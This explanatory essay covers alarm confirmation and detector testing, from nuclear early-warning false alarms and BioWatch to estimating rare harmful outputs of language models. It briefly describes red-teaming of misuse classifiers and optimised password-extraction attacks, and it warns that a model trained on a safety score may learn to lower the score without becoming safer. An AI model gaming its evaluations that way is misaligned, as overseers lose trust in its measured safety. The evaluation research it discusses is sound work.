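An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and one launched from a submarine can take less, so officers watching for a nuclear attack have very little time to confirm an alarm. The American system relies on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the infrared light from a burning rocket motor, and a few minutes later ground radars detect the missile itself. Engineers call this dual phenomenology because the sensors respond to different physical effects. A fire or reflection that resembles a rocket motor in satellite data should not also show up on radar as a flying object.

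The senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the system after a series of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted how many events reached each level of review between January 1979 and June 1980:

| Level of review | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine conferences between duty officers | 3,703 |
| Duty officers' conferences about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
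| Threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences, which bring in the president | 0 |

The duty officers held about seven conferences a day. Some of the routine ones followed changes to the sensors, so not all were false alarms. A falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. Faults in the warning system's own computers and communications caused the other two. A second kind of sensor can correct a mistake by the first, but it can't stop a computer from displaying missiles that no sensor has detected.

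### False attacks on the screen

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command centres showed a Soviet attack. The screens displayed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Eight minutes later, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analyses the warning data, concluded that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

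The three centres agreed because they were all displaying the same false data. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that somebody had inadvertently fed a test scenario into the live computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes that a technician simply loaded the wrong tape, although the event is often called the training-tape incident, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Because the scenario simulated an attack, officers could not rely on the data looking implausible. They needed evidence from outside the computers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, they got it from the radar sites, which reported no attack.

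Working radars could hardly miss 1,400 missiles once they came into range, so the lack of radar detections was strong evidence against an attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* argues that the most important strategic role of warning satellites has been to reassure American and Russian leaders that they were not under attack.

The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Later, a display at the Pentagon also showed submarine-launched missiles.

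The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Hart and Goldwater report that the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Officers could tell that the sensors had detected nothing because data from the satellites and from the radars that watch for submarine missiles went directly to every command post as well as through NORAD. NORAD processed data from the other radars before sending them to the other posts, so officers there had less to compare when the display switched to land-based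 missiles.

But it took much longer to end the alert. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the timeline from declassified documents. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything at 2:28 and judged the information false at 2:40, yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading, by which time a real land-based missile could have arrived. Hart and Goldwater say the officer called the conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and thinks the officers gave the display far too much weight because their procedures required them to respond to it.

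The alarm may also be the source of the best-known story of these years. In it, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the 3 a.m. call better, since the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS.

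The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to Carter, reports that a software change meant to recognise the error did not immediately do so.

NORAD then changed the format of its line-check messages and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. It also built a separate test facility for $16 million, to keep test data out of the live computers. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. SAC changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This independent check takes time, and Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing a fault might be slow to recognise a real attack.

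### Petrov's five missiles

In the Soviet Union, a sensor rather than a computer caused a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that checked the system's warnings, judged them false.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes the alarm to sunlight that probably reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, the base and the satellite had lined up so that the reflected light reached the satellite. If so, the later apparent launches did little to confirm the first, because they were also reflections of the sun seen by the same satellite.

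According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it would not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so at first this was little evidence against an attack. Radar gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning, and they had built the satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. Waiting for radar to confirm every satellite alarm would have used up most of the time the satellites were meant to gain.

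Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with just five missiles. A faulty system was much more likely than an American attack to produce a report of five missiles, so by Bayes' rule the small number was evidence of a false alarm. He also distrusted the new satellites. His judgement was sound, but higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans did not call for launching missiles on a satellite warning alone, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far.

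The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, in a different orbit, as a backup. The two satellites looked at the American bases from very different angles, so at least one would always be free of reflections. This was not dual phenomenology, because both satellites detected infrared light. Two sensors of the same type can therefore confirm each other's alarms if the known cause of error can't affect both at once, though they may still share undiscovered causes.

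### AI in early warning

Governments have said more about keeping AI away from launch decisions than about how it should handle warnings. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. But the Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, expects AI to arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The human making the final decision may therefore depend on an AI system's assessment of what is happening.

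The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes these plans and several other proposals. One is to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, which the American satellite system was already doing in 1980. Better software might do this more accurately, but it would still be examining the same infrared data. Another proposal is to look for odd sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. This could help more because it checks for a cause of false alarms instead of re-examining the supposed missile.

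Combining radar and satellite data could make confirmation faster, since software can detect at once when the two conflict. But an officer who sees only the combined verdict can't tell whether two sensors gave matching readings or the software made a mistake, so officers always need to be able to see the separate readings too. Podvig points out that in 1980 officers trusted a simple display of numbers even though they also had direct sensor data, and asks what would happen with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not show whether the alarm was real if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

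### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also confirm alarms in stages. A customer submits a sequence, and software compares it with the genes of dangerous microbes and toxins. American government guidance, first issued in 2010, recommends that companies screen customers as well as sequences and follow up when either check raises a concern.

A match can be harmless for two reasons. The sequence may come from a harmless organism that shares some genes with a dangerous one, as with BioWatch's false alarms. Or it may come from a dangerous microbe, but the customer wants it for a vaccine or a diagnostic test. A biologist can often recognise the first kind by studying the sequence more closely, but can't tell from the sequence what the customer plans to do with it.

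In a hypothetical example, a company's software flags 1,000 orders, one of which is malicious. Another 600 contain sequences that only resemble dangerous ones, and the other 399 are for legitimate research on sequences that are actually dangerous. A biologist correctly clears all 600. The company then investigates the customers who placed the remaining 400 orders, using a check with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate.

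| Stage | Malicious orders still flagged | Harmless orders still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software match | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Biologist studies the sequence | 1 | 399 | 0.25% |
| Company investigates the customer | 0.9 on average | about 20 | 4% |

Review by a second biologist, even a more expert one, would leave precision at 0.25%, because the 399 research orders do contain dangerous sequences. The customer check raises precision because it uses different evidence, but it has a one-in-ten chance of clearing the malicious order.

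The order of the stages affects how much work they take. If a biologist needs ten minutes per sequence and a customer check takes two hours, the two stages take about 970 hours. Investigating all 1,000 customers without the biologist's review would take 2,000 hours and delay 600 more harmless orders.

Unlike a missile-warning officer, a DNA company can hold an order until it is satisfied that the order is legitimate. The delay may frustrate a scientist or lose the company a sale, but it does not bring an attack any closer. The company can use the time to ask the customer's institution about the project, and the institution's answer is better evidence than the customer's own explanation.

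## Testing a detector when real events almost never occur

An operator can measure a detector's false alarms on ordinary data, but not its misses. Nearly all ordinary cases are harmless, so the operator only has to count the alarms. Counting misses would require real attacks that the detector had failed to flag. BioWatch's first 2 million samples gave a good estimate of its false-positive rate but not of its sensitivity, because they included no known attack.

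Testers therefore create artificial threats, or look for natural events that resemble real threats. These substitutes can reveal serious faults, but each leaves out something that a real attack would include. Even a perfect test result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial of a detector has the same chance p of going wrong, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go right is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a perfect run 5% of the time is the solution of:

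(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, (1 − p)^n is about 0.05 when np is about 3. This gives the 95% upper limit of 3/n used earlier for BioWatch's alarms, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials | What never happened | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million harmless cases | A false alarm | A false-positive rate below one in a million |
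| 30 test releases | A miss | Sensitivity above 90% |
| BioWatch's 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014 | A real attack | Precision below about 2% |

BioWatch has about 600 samplers, each producing one filter a day, so collecting 3 million filters would take almost 14 years. A single false alarm among them would raise the upper limit on the false alarm rate to about 1.6 in a million. Test releases are harder to arrange than harmless cases. In a test of 30 releases, one miss would lower the sensitivity that the results support from 90% to about 85%. To support a sensitivity of 99%, a detector would have to catch about 300 releases in a row.

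The 2% in the last row is only an upper limit. That limit would be 6% if the 149 alarms came from just 50 separate episodes, because a single patch of harmless bacteria could set off several samplers.

### Artificial outbreaks in real health data

Health departments have years of real patient counts, but these include almost no biological attacks. *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, by Mandl, Reis and Cassa, describes how to simulate attacks by adding invented patients to the real counts. New York's health department did this with its 300 artificial outbreaks.

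The tester chooses the size, length and shape of each simulated outbreak. A five-day outbreak might add ten patients every day, rise steadily from five to 25, or double each day from two to 32. The tester then shifts the start dates between runs, for example from days 1, 11 and 21 to days 2, 12 and 22, so that outbreaks fall on both quiet and busy days. The gaps between outbreaks give the software time to return to normal. If a hospital's daily count usually differs from the forecast by about 20 patients, the tester should try outbreaks that add from zero to at least 40 patients a day.

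This method is good for comparing two designs because it tests both on the same outbreaks and the same background. Mandl and colleagues held false alarms at about one a month and found that looking at a week of data instead of a single day more than doubled sensitivity.

Adding invented patients to real records is less reliable as a measure of how many real outbreaks a system would catch. The measured sensitivity depends partly on whether the tester counts days or outbreaks. If the software flags a five-day outbreak on three of the days, its sensitivity is 60% per day but 100% per outbreak. The tester also adds the invented patients after the software has sorted real patients into syndromes, so the test misses sorting errors. If the software would have put three in ten of the invented patients in the wrong category, a real outbreak of ten extra patients would look like one of seven. Mandl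 and colleagues suggest inserting the patients earlier to test this step too. The basic method also ignores the fact that hospitals send some records late.

Most researchers have used real outbreaks instead. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations, of which 73% used only real outbreaks, 17% only artificial data and 10% both. Using real outbreaks avoids assumptions about how an outbreak would look, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one. A study of meningitis in Africa defined an epidemic as either 70 or 100 cases per 100,000 people in a year, and each detection method's measured performance depended on which definition was used. Historical records may also omit outbreaks that nobody noticed, which are the ones a detector is most likely to have missed too.

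A tester who uses an artificial outbreak knows exactly when it started and how many patients it added. Watkins and colleagues recommend combining several approaches, but only 14% of the evaluations did. One compromise is to give the artificial outbreak the shape of a real one. Researchers did this with the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, where a Soviet weapons plant released anthrax, by adding a similar outbreak to records of medicine sales.

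### Engineered particles in real sewage

A wastewater laboratory can go further and add a physical target to a real sample, which is called a spike-in. The Nucleic Acid Observatory reported testing its chimera detector, which looks for the joins in engineered viruses, this way. Its partners at the University of Missouri divided one sample of city sewage into four portions. They added a different engineered particle, made from a laboratory strain of HIV, to each of three portions and left the fourth alone as a control.

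| Portion | Read pairs sequenced | From the added particle | Containing a join | Joins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle v549 | 780 million | 291,528 | 7,540 | 6,714 (89%) |
| Particle Puro | 786 million | 8,383 | 149 | 118 (79%) |
| Particle v530 | 668 million | 329 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Control | 840 million | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The detector found all three particles, including one that supplied only about one read pair in 2 million. It flagged an average of 85% of the read pairs that contained a join, compared with 71% in the group's earlier simulations. The group had not yet investigated why the detector did better on real sewage. The three stray read pairs in the control probably came from contamination between samples.

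This test provides much stronger evidence than a simulation because the particles went through the same extraction, sequencing and software as everything else in the sewage. But they came from laboratory stock and had not been shed by an infected person or carried through miles of sewer. The laboratory had measured the concentration of only one type of particle, so the test could not establish the smallest amount the system would detect.

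All three particles also came from the same strain of HIV. The 85% is an average over thousands of read pairs, but the test included only three engineered designs. Detecting all three shows only that sensitivity is probably above about 37% for designs of that kind, and it does not give a reliable estimate for other viruses.

The control was too small to measure false alarms. At the rate in the detector's original trial, 840 million read pairs would produce about a third of an alert on average. The larger monitoring programme provides far better evidence about false alarms.

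### How DHS tested BioWatch

Nobody can release live anthrax in a city to test BioWatch. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2015, there was not even a test chamber that could hold a sampler and the other equipment while safely containing the live microbes. DHS relied on four main tests:

| Part tested | What the testers used | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, in a chamber | Killed versions of four of the five threat agents | City dirt, the fifth agent, and possible decay during 24 hours on a filter |
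| Filter washing and DNA extraction | Killed versions of the same four agents | Losses between these steps and the others |
| Air collection | A harmless stand-in for anthrax, and artificial particles | Most combinations of temperature and humidity |
| PCR tests | DNA from the agents and their relatives | Organisms in city air that were not on the test list |

The US Navy also released a harmless stand-in for one agent outdoors, and the BioWatch equipment detected it. But the testers did not systematically vary the concentration or measure it independently, so they could not calculate the smallest amount the system would detect. They also had to use a different PCR test from the one that looks for the real agent. As routine quality control, laboratories test filters spiked with killed microbes, much as airports show images of weapons to X-ray screeners. These checks use only one concentration,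 so they can reveal a failure in the process but cannot establish the smallest amount it would detect.

GAO accepted that some of these gaps were unavoidable. It mainly criticized DHS for never setting performance requirements. The department said that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. A chamber test can show the lowest concentration that a sampler reliably detects, but DHS had not worked out whether samplers that sensitive, in their existing locations, would detect an attack of that size.

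DHS officials said computer models made this connection. GAO found that one set of studies modelled imaginary systems with samplers in ideal positions. The studies that helped DHS choose the real positions covered only one of the five agents and used a 2004 test of an older version of the equipment.

Those studies also used a measure called "fraction of population protected", which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. For example, if nine simulated attacks infected 10,000 people each and a tenth infected 910,000, a system that detected only the tenth would score 91% on a measure weighted this way, even though it missed nine of the ten attacks that DHS said it could detect. The weighting makes sense for deciding where to put samplers, but it does not answer the question DHS had set itself.

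The tests of Gen-3, the cancelled automated replacement, had the more basic problem of too few runs. DHS initially required a false-positive rate of one in 10 million, without specifying whether this meant per test, per day or something else. Its testers ran 20 trials per agent in one set of tests and 15 in another. Even 20 runs without a false alarm would have suggested only that the false-positive rate was below about 14%. If the requirement applied to each test, DHS would have needed about 30 million runs without a false alarm to verify it. A network of 600 machines running eight tests a day would take 17 years to complete that many.

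DHS officials replied that nobody could verify the required false-positive rate by experiment, and that testing had to fit within reasonable cost and time. They were right about the experiment, but that was a reason to change the requirement. GAO suggested that the department either find another measure or stop listing the rate as a key requirement.

Gen-3 also performed worse in the field than the laboratory tests had suggested. Testers used liquid washed from real BioWatch filters to check whether city dirt would interfere with the PCR tests, and they found no serious interference. But DHS had mixed the liquid from different places, which diluted any substance found at only one of them. In Chicago, machines on underground platforms broke down more often than the others, perhaps because of metal dust from train brakes. The programme office agreed that the earlier test had been too limited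 and said that it had planned stricter ones for the next phase. GAO pointed out that problems cost more to fix at that stage.

DHS agreed to all of GAO's recommendations but disputed several of the findings behind them. It said its tests had already established what BioWatch could do, that the population measure linked those results to attacks, and that it understood the uncertainties well enough. It promised to compile the uncertainties in one document by April 2016. GAO replied that programme officials had told it no such combined analysis existed. The officials also declined to explain how a score on the population measure would show which attacks the system could detect. DHS had evidence that BioWatch could detect some releases, but not enough to support its claim about attacks with 10,000 casualties.

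### Natural stand-ins and opponents who adapt

Some harmless events serve as unplanned tests of a detector, such as the 43 harmless engineered sequences that the chimera detector correctly flagged. Nobody had chosen these sequences to suit the detector, so in that respect they are more realistic than a spike-in. But nobody knows how many other engineered sequences the samples contained, so the 43 successes can't be used to calculate the detector's sensitivity. Seasonal flu can similarly stand in for an attack when testing disease surveillance, though it builds up more slowly than a large anthrax attack would.

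Planned tests can be easier than real attacks because the people who design them usually know what the detector is built to find. They may make the threat large enough that the detector should catch it, use a clean background, or insert the threat after the step where it would most likely have been missed. Tests can also understate a detector's performance. Most of New York's artificial outbreaks were very small, and the chimera detector did slightly better on real sewage than in simulation. A tester therefore has to check which way each simplification affects the result.

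None of these stand-ins reacts to the detector, but an attacker might. Suppose a detector catches 95% of one kind of attack and 20% of another. If 90% of attacks are of the first kind, its sensitivity is 87.5%. If attackers switch so that 90% are of the second kind, the same detector's sensitivity falls to 27.5%. Any estimate of sensitivity against human attackers therefore applies only to a particular mix of attacks at a particular time. Operators should report sensitivity separately for each kind of attack and measure it again when attackers change their methods.

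Red-teaming tests this directly, because the testers learn from their failures and try again, as Anthropic's paid testers did with its misuse classifiers. It is good at finding weaknesses but cannot show how often they would matter. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming deliberately concentrates on inputs that cause failures, so its success rate is not the probability of a failure in ordinary use. A search may also find a failure too rare to occur in practice, or miss a common one because the testers didn't try the inputs that cause it.

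The rule of three does not solve this problem, because it assumes independent trials. A thousand hours of unsuccessful red-teaming are not independent, since the testers share ideas and may be close to a breakthrough in the last hour.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

AI developers can run far more tests than an operator of air samplers can, but their tests also cover only a small fraction of real use. A safety evaluation may use a thousand requests, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the worst failures in a large deployment from a small test that contains no failures.

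A language model can give different answers to the same request, so each request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. The researchers measure this probability for every request in the test and study how the highest values rise as the number of requests grows. If p is the probability for one request, its score is:

score = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest requests, a graph of the score against the logarithm of the number of requests is often close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In an invented example, two points are enough to show the method:

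| Riskiest request in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million (10^−6) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (10^−2.67) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (10^−1.78) | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third between the first two rows, so the forecast assumes it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. If so, a model that looks very safe in a test of a thousand requests could give a harmful answer fairly readily to one request among 100,000.

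Jones and colleagues had another AI model write requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tested the method on them. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

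Those tests were favourable because the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests in response to the model, or users who find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, whereas a billion requests is a million times as many as a thousand.

The method did worse in a later test on real conversations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The paper forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

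A forecast based on a small test can fail when a large deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. One of the paper's experiments used human-like prompts to try to make a model reveal a password, with specially optimised attacks making up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 contained about three on average. The line drawn from the test results therefore described only the ordinary prompts. If results on ordinary requests are little guide to how a model handles the rare kind, no method of drawing the line can correct the forecast.

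Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its worst failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so developers should check the model with measurements they did not use in training.

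Other researchers make rare failures more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one such method, which samples answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of a model and weights each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of containing even one failure that rare. Each estimate applies to a single request, and producing severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous.

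Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly bad answer, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and one in ten of those produces the failure of interest, the overall probability is one in 1,000. Each stage is common enough to measure, so a few hundred tests can suffice. They tried this on answers that were far too long or repetitive, using artificially generated prompts. They say the results are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often users would see the problem.

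OpenAI tries to make the test more like real use. In its *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have a new model write a replacement. They count the problems in the new answers to forecast how often they will occur, then compare the forecast with real traffic after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing its behavior in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, among problems whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

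Few other methods have been checked so directly against later events. But replaying conversations works best for fairly common problems. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 1.3 million conversations could still happen as often as once in about 430,000. In a service that handled a billion conversations a day, it might then happen about 2,300 times daily.

### Secrecy and outside checks

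Operators have good reasons to keep some details private. Knowing where the air samplers are, or having a copy of the software that looks for engineered viruses, could help an attacker evade detection. AI companies must also protect their users' conversations. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well a detector works, and real attacks are too rare to provide the evidence.

BioWatch is an example of how secrecy can keep the public from evaluating a detector. DHS kept the studies behind its sampler positions in unpublished reports and spreadsheets, and GAO could review only some examples. The public had no way to learn that nobody had combined the test results into an analysis supporting the claim that the system could detect catastrophic attacks. GAO found this out because it could question officials and read internal documents, and it published its criticism without revealing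 the samplers' locations.

The best argument for trusted independent evaluators is that they can inspect what the public can't, then publish a judgement that leaves out the dangerous details. The operator has to accept some risk of a leak. Because the public has to trust the evaluator, the evaluator needs the right to publish unwelcome findings.

An evaluator may not need to see how the detector works. An independent laboratory could spike some sewage samples with engineered particles, leave others unspiked and send them all to the operator under code numbers. The operator would return a list of positives, and the laboratory would publish the number of hits, misses and false alarms. The software would remain private, and the operator could not adjust it to suit the answers. This matters because one Gen-3 manufacturer repeatedly changed its detection software and chemistry during testing,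 which delayed the tests and raised their cost.

Blind samples test a detector only on threats that the laboratory thinks to include, so evaluators also need data from ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see the most informative conversations about its models, because users' conversations are private. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls public collections of conversations such as WildChat a useful starting point for audits, but not a replacement for representative traffic.

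### What an operator should publish

Operators can publish most of what outsiders need to judge a detector without explaining how to defeat it:

- What counts as one case, how many cases the detector examined, and how much traffic or time it failed to cover.
- The number of alarms and what caused them, with harmless but correctly identified targets listed separately from errors.
- The performance that the system needs for its purpose, fixed before testing began.
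- The number of test threats, hits and misses for each broad kind of threat, with upper and lower limits as well as averages.
- Which parts of each test were real, who prepared it, and whether the people running the detector knew that a test was under way.
- The date of the latest tests, and any later change to the detector, its threshold or the threats it faces.
- Any forecasts made before release, and how they compared with later events.
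- What the operator has withheld and why, and which independent evaluators have seen it.

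## Choosing the alarm threshold and the response

An operator who knows how likely an alarm is to be real still has to decide whether to act on it. The decision depends on the burden of a needless response and the harm a timely one would prevent. A 1% chance of an attack justifies calling a few hospitals, but probably not evacuating a city.

### The decision rule

Let q be the probability that an alarm is real. If the alarm is false, responding wastes C, the cost of a needless response. If it is real, responding achieves B, which is the harm averted minus the cost of the response. On average, responding gains q × B and loses (1 − q) × C, so it is worthwhile when:

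q × B > (1 − q) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) × B gives:

q / (1 − q) > C / B

The left-hand side is the odds that the alarm is real, so the operator should act when those odds exceed the harm from a needless response divided by the net harm that acting would prevent.

Suppose a response costs $1 million and would avert $10 billion of harm in a real attack. Responding is justified if the odds of a real attack are better than 1 to 10,000. If one case in a million is a real attack, the odds that an alarm from the example detector (99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate) is real are about 1 to 1,000. The operator should therefore respond to every alarm, even though about 999 in 1,000 are false. A thousand needless responses would cost $1 billion, and the one useful response would avert ten times as much harm.

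### From odds to a threshold

The odds after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If p is the base rate, the rule becomes:

likelihood ratio > (C / B) × (1 − p) / p

With $10 billion of averted harm, the evidence needed is roughly as follows:

| Base rate | Ratio needed for a $1 million response | Ratio needed for a $100 million response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
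| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million |

The example detector's ratio of 990 justifies the cheaper response at a base rate of one in a million, but not at one in 100 million. In the top row, the cheaper response needs a ratio of only 1, which is no evidence at all, so it is on the verge of being worthwhile without an alarm. The right threshold also changes with events. If a credible warning makes an attack ten times as likely, the ratio needed to justify a response falls to a tenth of its usual value.

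When a detector produces a score, the operator should apply this test to the extra alarms that a lower threshold would add, not to all the alarms together. Suppose a lower threshold lets the example detector catch 99.5% of threats and flag 0.5% of harmless cases. The change adds 0.5 percentage points of sensitivity and 0.4 points of false positives, so the likelihood ratio for the extra alarms is 1.25. That is far below the required 100, even though the ratio for all the alarms together is 199. In a million cases, the extra alarms would cost $4 billion in needless responses and avert $50 million of harm on average. On a ROC curve, the ratio for the extra alarms is the slope, and the best threshold is where the slope has fallen to the required ratio.

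### How many false alarms a catastrophe can justify

The case for tolerating false alarms is strongest when the potential harm is enormous and the response is minor. If responding is worthwhile at odds of 1 to 10,000 that an alarm is real, an operator could respond to thousands of false alarms for each real one and still be better off than if it ignored them all. Even a long record of false alarms would not refute this policy, because by the rule of three it would take about 30,000 alarms without an attack to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is real. At BioWatch's average of 11 alarms a year, that would take more than 2,600 years.

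The argument is also flawed because it can justify almost any number of alarms if someone claims a large enough harm. Suppose somebody claims that the response would avert $10 trillion in harm, as it might in an engineered pandemic. The required odds fall to 1 to 10 million. At a base rate of one in a million, under the rule, every case then warrants a response even without an alarm. That means a million responses, at a total cost of $1 trillion, for each real threat.

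Two corrections make the rule harder to abuse. First, it should account for repeated responses, because the tenth evacuation in a year disrupts more than the first and fewer people believe the warning. Second, it should account for other uses of the money. If spending on vaccines averts ten dollars of harm per dollar, a response to an alarm should do at least as well, which raises the required odds roughly tenfold.

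Responses can also do harm. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* simulated an anthrax release over eastern Massachusetts, a region of about 2.5 million people. After an alarm, everyone at risk would start a 60-day course of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which gives some people side effects severe enough to send them to the emergency room. Detecting the attack within three days would save about $18 billion, including the value placed on lives. If a needless course cost $100 per person in drugs, staff time and side effects, a false alarm would cost $250 million. The odds that an alarm was real would then have to be at least about 1 to 72 to justify the response, a far stricter requirement than 1 to 10,000.

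Even 1 to 72 may be too lenient, because the researchers assumed that antibiotics would reach everyone within a day, work perfectly and kill nobody. A real city would probably do worse on all three counts, which would reduce the benefit of acting.

Nobody knows the base rate or the averted harm precisely. If the base rate is between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and the averted harm is between $1 billion and $100 billion, a $1 million response could require a likelihood ratio anywhere from 1 to 10,000. People at opposite ends of that range can't use the rule to settle their disagreement. The rule is more useful for working out what a decision implies. An official who refuses to spend $1 million on an alarm with odds of 1 to 1,000 of being real must believe that acting would avert less than $1 billion in harm, and colleagues can then question that estimate.

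### When investigators are scarce

The decision rule assumes that somebody is available to respond to each alarm. Often the number of investigators is the real limit. In an invented example, a detector examines a million cases a week and the staff can investigate 100 alarms. If they pick alarms at random, the results depend on the threshold like this:

| Threats flagged | False alarms per week | Threats investigated, with staff for 100 alarms | Threats investigated, with staff for 1,000 |
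|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 2% | 20% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 90% | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 50% |

The small team should choose the setting that flags 90% of threats. If it lowered the threshold to flag 99%, it would investigate only 10% of threats instead of 90%, because it could read only one alarm in ten. The staff could avoid most of this loss by reading the highest-scoring alarms first, but then the effective threshold would depend on how many alarms they had time to read.

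With a fixed team, the best threshold depends on how many alarms the team can handle, not on the cost of harm. The cost rule still helps decide whether the team is big enough. Suppose one catastrophic threat arrives every ten years and investigating it would avert $10 billion in harm. Expanding the team's capacity from 100 alarms a week to 1,000 would catch another 9% of threats, which is worth about $90 million a year. At half an hour per alarm, this would take about 11 more people. Their salaries would be a small fraction of $90 million, so the operator should hire them before accepting the stricter threshold.

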